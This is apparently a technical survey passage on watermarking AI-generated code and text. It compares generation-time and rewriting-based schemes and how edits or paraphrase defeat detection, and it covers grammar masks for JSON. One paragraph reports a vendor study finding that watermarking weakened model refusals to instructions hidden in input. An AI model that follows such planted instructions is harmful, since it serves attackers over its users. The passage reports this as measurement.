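SynMark would preserve the correct operator in the last three rows with greedy decoding, but with random sampling it would still get the second row wrong half the time. It keeps the full bias for leads below 2 to keep the signal strong, so it offers no protection where the model is most uncertain.

Xu and colleagues tested SynMark on HumanEval against four other watermarks that carry messages:

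| Model | Pass@1, no watermark | Pass@1, SynMark | Pass@1, best competitor | Message bits recovered, SynMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-1.5B | 40.24% | 36.99% | 26.83% | 80.26% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.95% | 19.72% | 8.54% | 88.52% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 34.76% | 27.03% | 16.46% | 86.99% |

SynMark did much less damage than its competitors, but it still reduced the number of working programs by 8% to 22%. Removing the bias rule from OpenCoder lowered pass@1 to 25.61%, but the same experiment also removed the trained component that assigns each position to a part of the message, so the bias rule's contribution is unclear.

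That component helps the message survive edits by learning to treat equivalent versions of a program alike. After Xu and colleagues renamed every identifier in CodeLlama's programs, SynMark still recovered 82% of the bits, though guessing would recover half. If errors are independent, a rate of 88.52% per bit gives only a 38% chance of getting all eight bits right. The tests covered only marked code, so they don't measure the false positive rate.

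### Rewriting the finished program

*Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) reports that realistic edits easily defeat detection, and suggests marking a program's syntax tree instead. A syntax tree is the structure a parser extracts from code, without layout or comments. Several newer methods work on this tree after the model has generated the code.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, use pairs of equivalent forms. One rule converts between a loop and a list comprehension:

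```
for i in range(n):           # state 0
    L[i] = i

L = [i for i in range(n)]    # state 1
```

MATRIX marks a program in four steps:

1. Parse the program and list every place where a rule applies in either direction.
2. Turn the message into a slightly longer string of bits, so that the detector can correct some errors.
3. Choose a state for each place so that the states satisfy a set of secret equations.
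4. Rewrite each place to match its state.

In a simplified version, one equation might require three states to add up to an odd number. MATRIX could then use the comprehension and leave the other two places in state 0, or put all three in state 1. It picks a solution at random, which makes the pattern harder for an attacker to learn. The detector parses the program, reads the states and checks the equations.

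MATRIX puts a second copy of the mark in variable names, and either copy is enough for detection. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, it changed `factorial` to `Factorial_val` and `n += 1` to `N = N + 1`. An attacker then replaced the names, using a random string of letters for one of them, but the detector still found the mark in the program's structure.

Choi and colleagues' method combines eight pairs of equivalent forms with four naming styles. In a function that checks for prime numbers, it makes these changes:

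```
if num_val <= 1:        ->  if 1 >= NumVal:
if num_val % i == 0:    ->  if 0 == NumVal % i:
```

A secret key assigns each change to one bit of a coded 24-bit identifier, such as "gpt4". In longer files, each bit is read by a vote across several places in the code, so it can survive a few edits. This is called spread-spectrum marking, after a radio technique that spreads a signal over many frequencies to resist interference.

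Rewriting can also use free choices that a watermark applied during generation barely affects. If the model names a counter `i` with probability 0.98 and `j` otherwise, a green list at δ = 2 makes the name green only 53% of the time. A rewriting tool can rename the counter whenever the watermark requires it.

### How much each approach breaks

Nie and colleagues compared pass rates before and after marking. They could not run SWEET on GPT-4, because it has to change the model's logits:

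| Benchmark and model | Unmarked | MATRIX | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, GPT-4 | 68.01% | 67.87% | – |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 | 82.32% | 82.32% | – |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 71.28% | 71.28% | – |
| HumanEval, StarCoder | 35.98% | 35.98% | 33.54% |
| MBPP, StarCoder | 50.40% | 50.40% | 42.80% |

MATRIX's largest loss was 0.14 points, on the APPS set of programming problems. SWEET's largest loss was 7.60 points, on MBPP, where MATRIX lost nothing. The MATRIX team made these measurements itself and excluded programs of fewer than five lines.

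Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *RoCoMark*. Nearly all the programs marked by three rewriting methods, including their own, still passed. SWEET did worse, especially on APPS. However, they counted only problems where the unmarked program had passed. A rewriting tool edits that same program, whereas SWEET generates a new one, which might fail even without a watermark.

SWEET's losses also vary between studies. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, code marked with SWEET scored slightly higher on HumanEval than unmarked code, with a pass@1 of 54.88% against 53.05%. The difference is three problems, which could easily be chance. The evidence that rewriting does less damage is still strong, because rewriting starts from a finished program and makes only changes meant to preserve its behaviour.

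Unit tests can miss the cases where a rewrite changes that behaviour. The loop above modifies an existing list, while the comprehension creates a new one. If another variable refers to the old list, it reflects the change only when the loop is used. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is safe for numbers but joins two strings in the opposite order. Choi and colleagues checked that all 1,750 of their marked files could be parsed, but a file with swapped strings would also parse.

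Renaming has similar risks. In one RoCoMark example, the tool changed a function's parameters from `arr` and `n` to `ENDPOINTS` and `N`. This would break any other file that calls the function with `arr=...`, although a test that passes the values by position would still succeed. Names like these also make code harder to read, and pass rates do not measure readability.

### What removes the mark

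Formatters are a problem mainly for marks that depend on layout. When Nie and colleagues ran the formatter Black on code marked by MATRIX, the detector still found 97% to 100% of the marks. It found 92% to 98% after they ran an automatic refactoring tool. ACW, an older rewriting method, did poorly in both tests.

Rewriting by another language model is much more destructive. MATRIX's detector found the mark in just over half of the programs after GPT-4o had rewritten them. None of Choi and colleagues' 250 marks survived a rewrite by GPT-4.1, but their detector has to recover a full 24-bit identifier, so the two results are not directly comparable. Choi and colleagues also prove that no mark made of equivalent forms can survive if a model rewrites a program using only what the program does, because the marked and unmarked versions do the same thing.

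Marks made during generation also weaken. STONE's AUROC on HumanEval+ fell from 0.777 to 0.600 after ChatGPT paraphrased the code. In *CODE ACROSTIC*, SWEET's detection rate fell from 87.20% to 16.46% when the detector saw only the code, without comments or surrounding explanation. Deleting comments does not affect MATRIX or the spread-spectrum method, because neither puts any of its mark in them.

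### Choosing when to mark

| | During generation | After generation |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the mark | Needs access to the model's logits | Needs a parser and rules for each language |
| Unfinished code | Can mark it | Usually cannot parse it |
| Short code | Weak signal | Often too few places to rewrite |
| Detection | Needs the tokenizer, and for some methods the model | Needs code that parses |

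Rewriting suits a service that delivers complete files, but it works much less well for an editor that suggests half a line. A chatbot that displays code as it writes would have to wait until the program was complete. The code must also be long enough to hold the mark. MATRIX could fit a four-bit message into only 70 of GPT-4's solutions to HumanEval's 164 problems. The smallest files that Choi and colleagues used averaged 42 lines.

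Neither approach helps with quotation. A quotation has no variable names to change, and even an equivalent wording would misquote the source. The approaches also don't help when a programmer asks for an exact copy of existing code.

### Training the model to leave a mark

A third approach changes the model's weights rather than intervening during sampling. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct to write working code that a second model, the detector, could recognise. For each prompt, the model wrote up to four programs. Each program's reward combined the share of unit tests it passed (weighted 0.6) with the detector's score (weighted 0.4). A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Training made higher-reward programs more likely, and the team periodically retrained the detector on the new output.

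On HumanEval, SWaRL's pass@1 was 58.22%, compared with 55.23% for the unmarked model and 42.01% for SWEET. The gain over the unmarked model may come from the extra training on unit tests. A fairer baseline would receive the same training without the watermark reward.

SWaRL's AUROC was 0.908 on MBPP but only 0.725 on HumanEval, where SWEET reached 0.798. Its detector also learns the model's style instead of checking choices against a secret key. No formula gives its false positive rate in advance, so a team would have to measure that rate on the kinds of human-written code it expects to check.

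## Watermarks that change the random draw and not the probabilities

Some watermarks keep the model's probabilities and change only the source of the randomness, computing it from a secret key and the last few tokens. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have deployed or published such watermarks.

These watermarks are distortion-free, so on average they should add no errors to code. However, they are hard to detect in text where the model has few choices, and they may make a model's answers to the same prompt less varied.

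### The Gumbel-max draw

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the oldest of these schemes in 2022, while working with OpenAI. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, set out how it writes a token:

1. Take the secret key and the context window, which is the last few tokens.
2. Use them to compute a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The same key, window and token always give the same number.
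3. Raise each number to the power $1/p_v$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token.
4. Write the token with the highest result.

$$x_t = \arg\max_v \; R_v^{1/p_v}$$

Suppose a program needs `<`, which the model gives a probability of 0.9, and the only alternative is `<=` at 0.1. Two made-up keys could lead to these results:

| | Number for `<` | Number for `<=` | Result for `<` | Result for `<=` | Token written |
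|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.03 | `<` |
| Key B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.60 | `<=` |

The wrong operator needs a very high number to win. If $R$ is the number for `<`, then `<=` wins only when its own number is above $R^{1/9}$, which has a chance of $1 - R^{1/9}$. Averaging over all values of $R$ gives

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - R^{1/9}\right) dR = 1 - \frac{9}{10} = 10\%$$

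This is the model's own error rate. A green list with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green would raise it to about 17%, averaged over all colourings. In the earlier example of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the chance of a flawless program stays at 90% under Gumbel-max, compared with 79% under the green list.

The detector recomputes $R$ for each token in the text, gives the token a score of $-\ln(1-R)$, and adds up the scores. The average score per token is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, where a high $R$ made a token more likely to be chosen. The sum for unmarked text follows a known distribution, so a team can calculate the false positive rate in advance.

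### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which marks Gemini's text and is the basis of Claude's watermark, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The generator draws a large set of candidates from the model's probabilities, so likely tokens appear many times, and pairs them up. For each round, the key and the context window determine a 0 or a 1 for every token in the vocabulary. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to the next round, which has new 0s and 1s, until one token is left. In practice, the software computes the tournament's effect without drawing every candidate.

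One round is enough to show why the probabilities survive. With `<` at 0.9 and `<=` at 0.1, the two candidates are both `<` in 81% of cases, both `<=` in 1%, and one of each in 18%. The watermark can influence only that 18%:

| Digits | Share of keys | Chance of writing `<=` |
|---|---|---|
| `<=` has 1, `<` has 0 | 25% | 19% |
| Both have the same digit | 50% | 10% |
| `<` has 1, `<=` has 0 | 25% | 1% |

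The average is again 10%. The detector looks up each token's digits and checks whether 1s make up more than the half expected by chance. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains both SynthID-Text and the green list, and includes a small interactive page for trying out detection.

### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, lets the provider set how much of the model's randomness the key can replace. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, presents an example from OpenAI's technical report. After "The morning was", the model has six possible next words, with these probabilities: warm (0.30), cold (0.25), mild (0.15), and calm, sunny and bright (0.10 each).

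1. The key and the context window sort the vocabulary into random blocks. Here {warm, calm} has a total probability of 0.40, {cold, sunny} 0.35 and {mild, bright} 0.25.
2. The generator builds a table with one row per block and several equally likely columns. Every cell has a secret score, and the generator moves probability towards the high-scoring cells.
3. The key selects a column, which gives the blocks new probabilities. In the example they become 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27.
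4. The generator draws a block with fresh randomness, then a word within it in the original proportions. It draws "cold".

In this column, the chance of "cold" rises from 25% to 49%, while the chance of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. The other columns must offset these changes, because each row of the table has to add up to the block's original probability.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, write the second step as an optimal-transport problem, a standard way of matching two sets of probabilities at the best total score:

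$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{b,j} \pi(b,j)\,G_{bj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, P^{\text{blk}} \otimes \tfrac{1}{m}\right) \le \beta\,H(P)$$

Here $\pi(b,j)$ is the probability in the cell for block $b$ and column $j$, and $G_{bj}$ is the cell's secret score. There are $m$ columns, and $P^{\text{blk}}$ holds the blocks' original probabilities. The left side of the constraint measures how strongly the choice of block depends on the column. The right side is a fraction β of the token's entropy. At β = 0 the generator samples normally, and a higher β gives a stronger watermark.

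If the two operators from the earlier example are each in their own block, with two columns and β = 0.1, one column can raise the chance of `<=` to about 17%, and the other then has to lower it to about 3%. The budget limits the average loss of entropy, so the loss at a single position under a particular key can be larger.

### The signal fades as the model becomes certain

All three signals shrink to nothing as one token approaches a probability of 1:

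| Next token | Entropy (bits) | Gumbel-max, average score | SynthID-Text, chance of a 1 in a single round | textGrain, budget at β = 0.2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 | 1.000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.007 | 50.05% | 0.002 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.26 | 54.5% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 62.5% | 0.20 |
| Ten equally likely | 3.32 | 2.93 | 72.5% | 0.66 |

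When the model is nearly certain of the next token, these schemes have little effect on the choice, and they need no threshold to achieve this. In Gumbel-max, raising even a high random number to the power $1/p$ makes it almost zero when $p$ is tiny, so an unlikely token rarely wins. In a tournament, nearly every candidate is the same token, so nearly every match ends the same way. In textGrain, the budget goes to zero.

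That is probably what Anthropic meant when it wrote in an August 2026 article that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required. The same article says that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" the watermark "would have nothing to act on". Anthropic's help page says the company applies watermarking at the model level. Both descriptions are consistent with a watermark that is always on but has less effect as the next word becomes more predictable.

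Taken literally, though, the statement is too strong, because the model can be uncertain even where only one answer is right. If a program needs `<` and the model gives `<=` a 10% chance, the watermark affects which one is picked. The model will output the wrong operator in 10% of such cases, as it would with ordinary sampling. The watermark is harmless here because it doesn't change the error rate.

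### Weaker detection

The main drawback of these watermarks is that they are hard to detect in text that allows little choice of words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own figures for textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. For psychology content, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI calls the rates for mathematics "substantially lower". Code probably has the same problem, since it also allows less choice of words.

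How well Gumbel-max detection works on code depends heavily on how many likely options each free token has. Suppose a 57-token benchmark solution has 17 free tokens and 40 forced ones, each with a probability of 0.999. If each free token is a choice among ten equally likely names, the total score averages about 90, compared with 57 for unmarked text of the same length. A threshold of 92 would catch roughly four in ten marked solutions, with a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A green list could not average a z-score above 2.3 on the same program. If each free token is a choice between only two equally likely names, the Gumbel-max total averages 66, and the detector would catch about three in ten marked solutions even at a false positive rate of 5%.

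Giving more weight to uncertain tokens improves detection here, as it did for green lists. TextSeal's detector runs a smaller model over the text to estimate each token's entropy, then multiplies the token's score by a weight between 0.1 and 1. Unlike SWEET, it doesn't exclude any tokens from the score.

Edits can also weaken the mark more than they weaken a green list. *RMCW* reports that, on 500-token news passages at a false positive rate of 1%, synonym substitution cut detection of Aaronson's watermark from 98.9% to 21.1% and detection of the green list from 99.7% to 69.5%. Each new word also changes the context windows of the words after it, so each edit removes more evidence when the watermark uses a longer window.

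### Repeated answers and repeated mistakes

Gumbel-max gives the same answer every time when the key and the prompt are fixed. A programmer who asks for another attempt after a failed test gets the same broken program, so pass@k equals pass@1 for every k.

The guarantee that Gumbel-max adds no errors holds on average over keys, but a provider may use the same key for months. This hardly matters in varied text, because every new context window produces new random numbers, but it can matter a great deal in structured data. For example, a model might read thousands of applications and complete the field `"approved":` with `true` or `false`. If the window covers only the name of the field, every record uses the same two random numbers.

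If the key gives `true` the random number 0.30 and `false` 0.95, Gumbel-max writes `true` only when the model's probability for it is above 0.96, so every application at 0.9 is refused. Across all keys, the cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error rate on records at 0.9, averaged over keys, is therefore still 10%, but nine keys in ten produce no errors on these records and the tenth makes every answer wrong. Ajith and colleagues found a similar problem with green lists and one-word answers, and the remedy is also to test several keys and report the worst result.

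#### Repetition within one answer

A window can also come up twice in a single answer. Gumbel-max then reuses the same random numbers and tends to select the same token again, which can make the model repeat itself in a loop. Each token, taken alone, still has the right probability on average, which researchers call single-token non-distortion. The answer as a whole does not, so Gumbel-max lacks the stronger property, single-sequence non-distortion.

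Suppose a program has five comparisons after identical windows, each with a 90% chance of being right. With ordinary sampling, all five are right 59% of the time. With reused numbers and unchanged probabilities, all five are right 90% of the time and all five are wrong 10% of the time. Repetition can therefore raise the pass rate of a program that needs consistency, but it would do harm where a program needs variety, such as in a list of different test inputs.

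The usual repair is repeated context masking, in which the generator keeps track of the windows that have appeared in the answer and samples normally when one recurs. Sander, Chang and colleagues left this out of their main tests because they consider repeats rare with windows of three or more tokens. In *TextSeal2*, a follow-up from the same group, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) say that windows repeat often in code and long reasoning. A team that tests only on prose could easily miss these repeats. Masking works only within a single answer, so it would not help with the applications above.

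Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, take the random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of using windows. The detector looks for the stretch of the sequence that best fits the text. Their guarantee covers the joint distribution of the generated text, but only up to a maximum amount.

### Restoring variety

Answers vary only if some of the randomness comes from outside the key. SynthID-Text keeps some of this outside randomness because it draws its candidates again each time, and textGrain keeps whatever its budget leaves.

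TextSeal uses two keys and picks one at random for each token. Where two names are equally likely, two runs choose the same name 75% of the time if the keys are used equally often, compared with 50% under ordinary sampling and 100% under plain Gumbel-max. But the detector has no record of which key was used for each token, so it averages the scores from both. This halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2.

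TextSeal2 removes that loss by merging the two keys into one before the draw. It then mixes the result with fresh noise, using a formula from an earlier watermark called AutoMark. The generator first turns each $R_v$ into a value $z_v$ that follows the standard normal distribution, and then computes

$$y_v = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon_v + \rho\,z_v$$

Here $\varepsilon_v$ is new random noise for each token. The generator converts $y_v$ back to a number between 0 and 1 and uses it in the Gumbel-max draw. At ρ = 1 the key fully determines these numbers, and at ρ = 0 it has no influence. For any ρ, the numbers are still evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the draw preserves the model's probabilities.

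Mistral's system, described in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026), chooses one of $L$ hidden sets of keys for each request. The developers tested values of $L$ from 1 to 64. To see what that could mean for code, suppose a model solves a problem on half its attempts, a programmer asks for ten programs, and the chosen keyring fully determines each answer:

| Keyrings | Chance that at least one of ten programs works |
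|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 92.3% |
| 16 | 99.3% |
| 64 | 99.8% |
| Ordinary sampling | 99.9% |

Sixteen keyrings recover nearly all of pass@10. More keyrings make detection slightly harder, because the detector has to allow for every keyring the request might have used. Mistral also offers the AutoMark formula as an option, which adds variety but slightly weakens detection.

Comparing watermarks is fair only when their answers are equally varied. TextSeal2's developers did this with Qwen3.5-9B on everyday questions. They measured how many 200-token answers the detector caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

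| Method | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. In these tests, replacements made up about a third of the text, and the older methods left them unmarked or marked them with another key. A speculative method designed for textGrain raised its rate to 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. textGrain also has to solve its transport problem at every token, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds in Meta's version.

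Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% on 256-token outputs, also at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and places Keyrings ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 with a similar loss of variety. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. Each developer found its own method to be among the best, but they used different texts, lengths and settings, so the ranking is still unsettled.

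### Evidence on quality

The largest test appears in the 2024 *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic, compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Live traffic includes requests for code, but, as explained earlier, pooled ratings can hide broken programs.

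Later tests are smaller but closer to exact tasks:

| Test | Result | Bearing on exact output |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal on 12 benchmarks, with Qwen3.5-27B at temperature 0.6 | Accuracy preserved | The benchmarks test reasoning, where a model may recover from a bad word before its final answer |
| TextSeal in 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages | No perceptible difference | Readers' impressions can miss a single wrong character |
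| Keyrings on served-quality and agentic benchmarks | No significant difference | Agentic tasks involve actions, such as tool calls, that may fail if one argument is wrong |

Anthropic also reports that its internal testing found no effect on content, creativity or readability. These are qualities of prose, and the company bases its assurance about code on how the watermark works.

In theory, average quality won't change, so benchmarks like these mainly check that the software meets the theory's assumptions. It might not if, for example, it applies the watermark before top-p removes unlikely tokens, or reuses the same random numbers when a window of tokens repeats. A pass rate on ordinary prompts would catch the first fault more reliably than the second.

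In *The Provenance Tax*, Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI agents, tested SynthID-Text on six models. It found that the watermark changed whether tool calls were correct and weakened refusals when an attacker had hidden instructions in the input. On some models, the watermark changed more outcomes than changing the temperature did.

A watermark that replaces the random numbers will turn some correct tool calls into wrong ones and some wrong calls into correct ones, just as a second unmarked run would, so a changed outcome is not necessarily worse. But tool calls follow fixed templates, so the same token windows recur, and a single unlucky key can favour the same mistake every time. The drop in refusals could have the same cause, because many refusals start with the same few words. Comparing several keys with repeated unmarked runs would separate this effect from ordinary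 chance.

### A distortion-free watermark that lost ten points

The strongest evidence against these schemes comes from *RMCW*, the October 2026 paper that supplied one of the earlier green-list results. On MBPP with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every watermark lowered pass@1, including the two that should not have:

| Method | Pass@1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 46.7% | – |
| EXP (Aaronson's watermark) | 36.6% | 10.1 |
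| Green list, δ = 2 | 35.7% | 11.0 |
| RMCW | 34.5% | 12.2 |
| PRC | 13.3% | 33.4 |

RMCW is a biased watermark. It divides the vocabulary into 17 bins and, at each step, raises the logits of the bin given by an error-correcting code, which helps the watermark survive deletions.

PRC stands for pseudorandom code, a secret string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key but that a key holder can still recognise after some bits have changed. The watermark writes each token as bits and makes each bit more likely to match the corresponding bit of the code whenever the model is uncertain about that bit. If the model gives the next bit a 90% chance of being 1, the watermark raises the chance to 100% when the code has a 1 and lowers it to 80% when the code has a 0, so the average remains 90%.

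EXP preserves each token's probability on average over keys. If its answers contain no repeated windows, its average pass@1 over keys must equal the unmarked model's under the same sampling settings. The ten-point gap in pass@1 must therefore come from something other than a change in average token probabilities.

The 10.1-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance. If the test used the 500 problems in MBPP's standard test set, with one program per problem, the loss is more than three times its standard error of 3.1 points.

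A watermark key could lower a benchmark score by bad luck. Benchmark prompts usually end with the same few tokens, so the same random numbers may decide how every answer begins. If those numbers favour, for example, a wordy introduction over starting the code, results could be worse on hundreds of problems at once. Repeated windows further into the program could lower the score more.

A difference in sampling settings could explain the whole loss. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 at 20 points in a program and a probability of 1 everywhere else. The model then writes the program correctly 82% of the time at temperature 1, 97% of the time at temperature 0.7, and every time with greedy decoding. If the unmarked model ran at a lower temperature than EXP, or with a top-p cut-off that EXP lacked, the measured loss would include the effect of EXP's extra randomness as well as any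 effect of the watermark.

The similarity of three of the losses supports the same conclusion. If the model gives each correct token in a 57-token program a probability of 0.999, the chance of flawless code would be 94% with EXP, 87% with the green list, and only 63% with RMCW at the bias of 5 that its developers use on prose. Watermarks that differ this much should not all lose 10 to 12 points unless most of the loss comes from something the watermarked runs share and the unmarked run lacks.

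PRC's result is even harder to reconcile with its theory. A pseudorandom code is meant to keep anyone without the key from telling marked output from unmarked output, but anyone could notice a fall from 46.7% to 13.3% by running the unit tests. Whatever the reason, the software in this experiment can't have preserved the model's normal output.

A control run with the same code and settings, but with fresh random numbers in place of the keyed ones, would identify the cause of EXP's lower pass@1. If pass@1 stayed near 36.6%, the cause would be the sampling settings, and if it rose to 46.7%, the cause would be the key or repeated windows. The existing comparison still matters to anyone who plans to deploy such a watermark, because users get the software with its faults and settings, and "distortion-free" in a paper's title doesn't guarantee that a particular implementation leaves code unaffected.

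### Theoretical limits

Detection uses the same entropy that gives a model's output its variety. Sander and colleagues state in *TextSeal2* that no distortion-free scheme can obtain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes from the model. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that a text is marked. Even a scheme that used all 0.65 bits in the earlier 57-token program would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.6 on average. With a 10-bit program, the factor could reach about 1,000 if the model gave up all its variety, but only 4 if the watermark used a fifth of the entropy.

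How close a scheme gets to this limit depends on its secret scores. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, most of the evidence comes from the rare cases where an unlikely token is chosen, so detection depends on how extreme the scores can be. SimplexWater uses scores with only two values. HeavyWater, a related design, draws scores from a distribution in which very large values are more common than in the Gumbel distribution, and it balances detection and distortion better than Gumbel-max. In code, however, the unlikely tokens that provide this evidence are often mistakes.

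textGrain pays for its variety most heavily in predictable text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee consider a text of $n$ tokens in which a share $n^{-p}$ still carries the mark after editing. The chance that the model departs from its most likely token is about $n^{-q}$, so a higher $q$ means more predictable text. They prove that detection becomes reliable as texts get longer under these conditions:

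| Watermark | Detectable when |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | $2p + q < 1$ |
| textGrain with a fixed number of columns | $2p + 2q < 1$ |

In free prose, where $q$ is 0, the two conditions are the same. For an unedited text, $p$ is 0, so Gumbel-max needs $q$ below 1 and textGrain needs it below ½. In a 10,000-token file, these limits correspond to departures from the most likely token at about 1 position in 10,000 for Gumbel-max and 1 in 100 for textGrain. Both conditions describe growth rates and ignore constant factors, so they do not predict what a detector would find in a particular file.

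The gap comes from textGrain's small table, which limits how extreme a score can be, and not from keeping some randomness. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a scheme that loses the same amount of entropy as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not. Adding columns as texts get longer narrows the gap, but a detector that simply adds up scores, as OpenAI's report proposes, then misses some of the marked texts. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's alternative tests for an excess of unusually high scores at several levels, and it doesn't require knowing the entropy budget or how much of the text someone has edited.

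A watermark needs even more entropy to survive editing. Mazor and colleagues' construction relies on tokens with a full bit of entropy, and few tokens in Shi and Gao's Verilog code had that much.

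## Structured data and quotation: format rules, banned tokens and copying filters

Developers also forbid some tokens outright to keep a record in the required format, block certain words, or stop a model from copying protected text. In structured data and quotation, this can do more harm than a watermark because the forbidden token may be the only correct one.

### How a grammar mask works

Programs often exchange data as JSON records. A schema states which fields a record must have and what kind of value each may hold, and a grammar mask enforces the schema while the model writes. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

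1. Update a parser with the text written so far.
2. Find the tokens that could still lead to a valid record.
3. Set the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. Draw a token from the rest, and repeat until the record is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a token $s$ as

$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)\,\mathbf{1}[s \in V_C]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s' \in V_C} P(s')$$

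Here $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens and $Z$ is their total probability. If the allowed tokens hold 60% of the probability, each becomes 1.67 times as likely.

The guarantee covers only finished records. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a parser could read 93.8% of Qwen3.5-27B's JSON answers with the mask, up from 82.4% without it. A length limit may explain the remaining failures, since a mask can't make the model close its brackets before it reaches the limit.

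The software also has to support the schema. Geng and colleagues tried six masking tools on thousands of real schemas in early 2025. On the hardest set from GitHub, OpenAI's tool accepted only 9% of the schemas but produced a valid record for each. XGrammar, an open-source tool, accepted 69% but produced valid records for only 41% of those. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still supported only part of the JSON Schema standard. None produced a valid record with a 369-field schema for US company filings.

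### Valid records with wrong values

A mask checks the form of a value, not its truth. Suppose a field accepts only `true` or `false`, and the model gives the right value, `true`, a probability of 0.9. A green-list watermark with a bias of 2 and half the vocabulary green changes the error rate as follows:

| Colours | Share of keys | Chance of writing `false` |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 50% | 10% |
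| `true` red, `false` green | 25% | 45% |
| `true` green, `false` red | 25% | 1.5% |

The average is about 17%, and every record still fits the schema. If the same tokens always precede the value, one key in four makes nearly half of these records wrong.

The mask alone can also cause a wrong value. Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that would otherwise write "89,000" in a number field. The mask blocks the comma, and the model continues with another zero, which gives 890000.

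### The order of the steps

A watermark that adds a constant to the logits gives the same result whether it runs before or after the mask. The mask sets the logits of disallowed tokens to minus infinity, which adding a constant doesn't change, and the allowed tokens get the same bonus in either order.

With top-p sampling, the effect of a bias depends on whether it is applied before or after truncation. At a cut-off of 0.9, truncating first leaves only `true`, so the bias has no effect. If a bias towards `false` is applied first, the probabilities become 0.55 for `true` and 0.45 for `false`. Both values survive the cut-off, and the error rate is 45%.

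The order also affects whether a token passes the entropy threshold. Suppose the model gives `true` 0.54, `false` 0.06 and an invalid `yes` 0.40 before masking. The entropy is 1.25 bits, above the 0.87-bit threshold in the earlier SWEET example, so the watermark would apply. After masking, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the watermark would not apply. The generator should therefore measure entropy after masking. A detector then needs the schema as well as the model, or it will count tokens that the generator skipped.

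### Format rules and accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether format rules make a model's answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models on reasoning problems and found that format restrictions lowered accuracy, and that stricter restrictions generally lowered it more. On classification tasks, JSON mode was often at least as accurate as free text, perhaps because fixed labels reduced the possible errors.

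Some of their worst results had causes other than masking. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 23.4% when it also specified a schema, with no mask in either case.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that sells structured-generation tools, Kurt found that one of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON and told the model only "You must use the tool". With a clearer prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 77% on the last-letter task with a mask and 73% without one. Geng and colleagues also measured gains of up to about four points on three reasoning tasks. Their best performer was Guidance, whose project hosts the benchmark.

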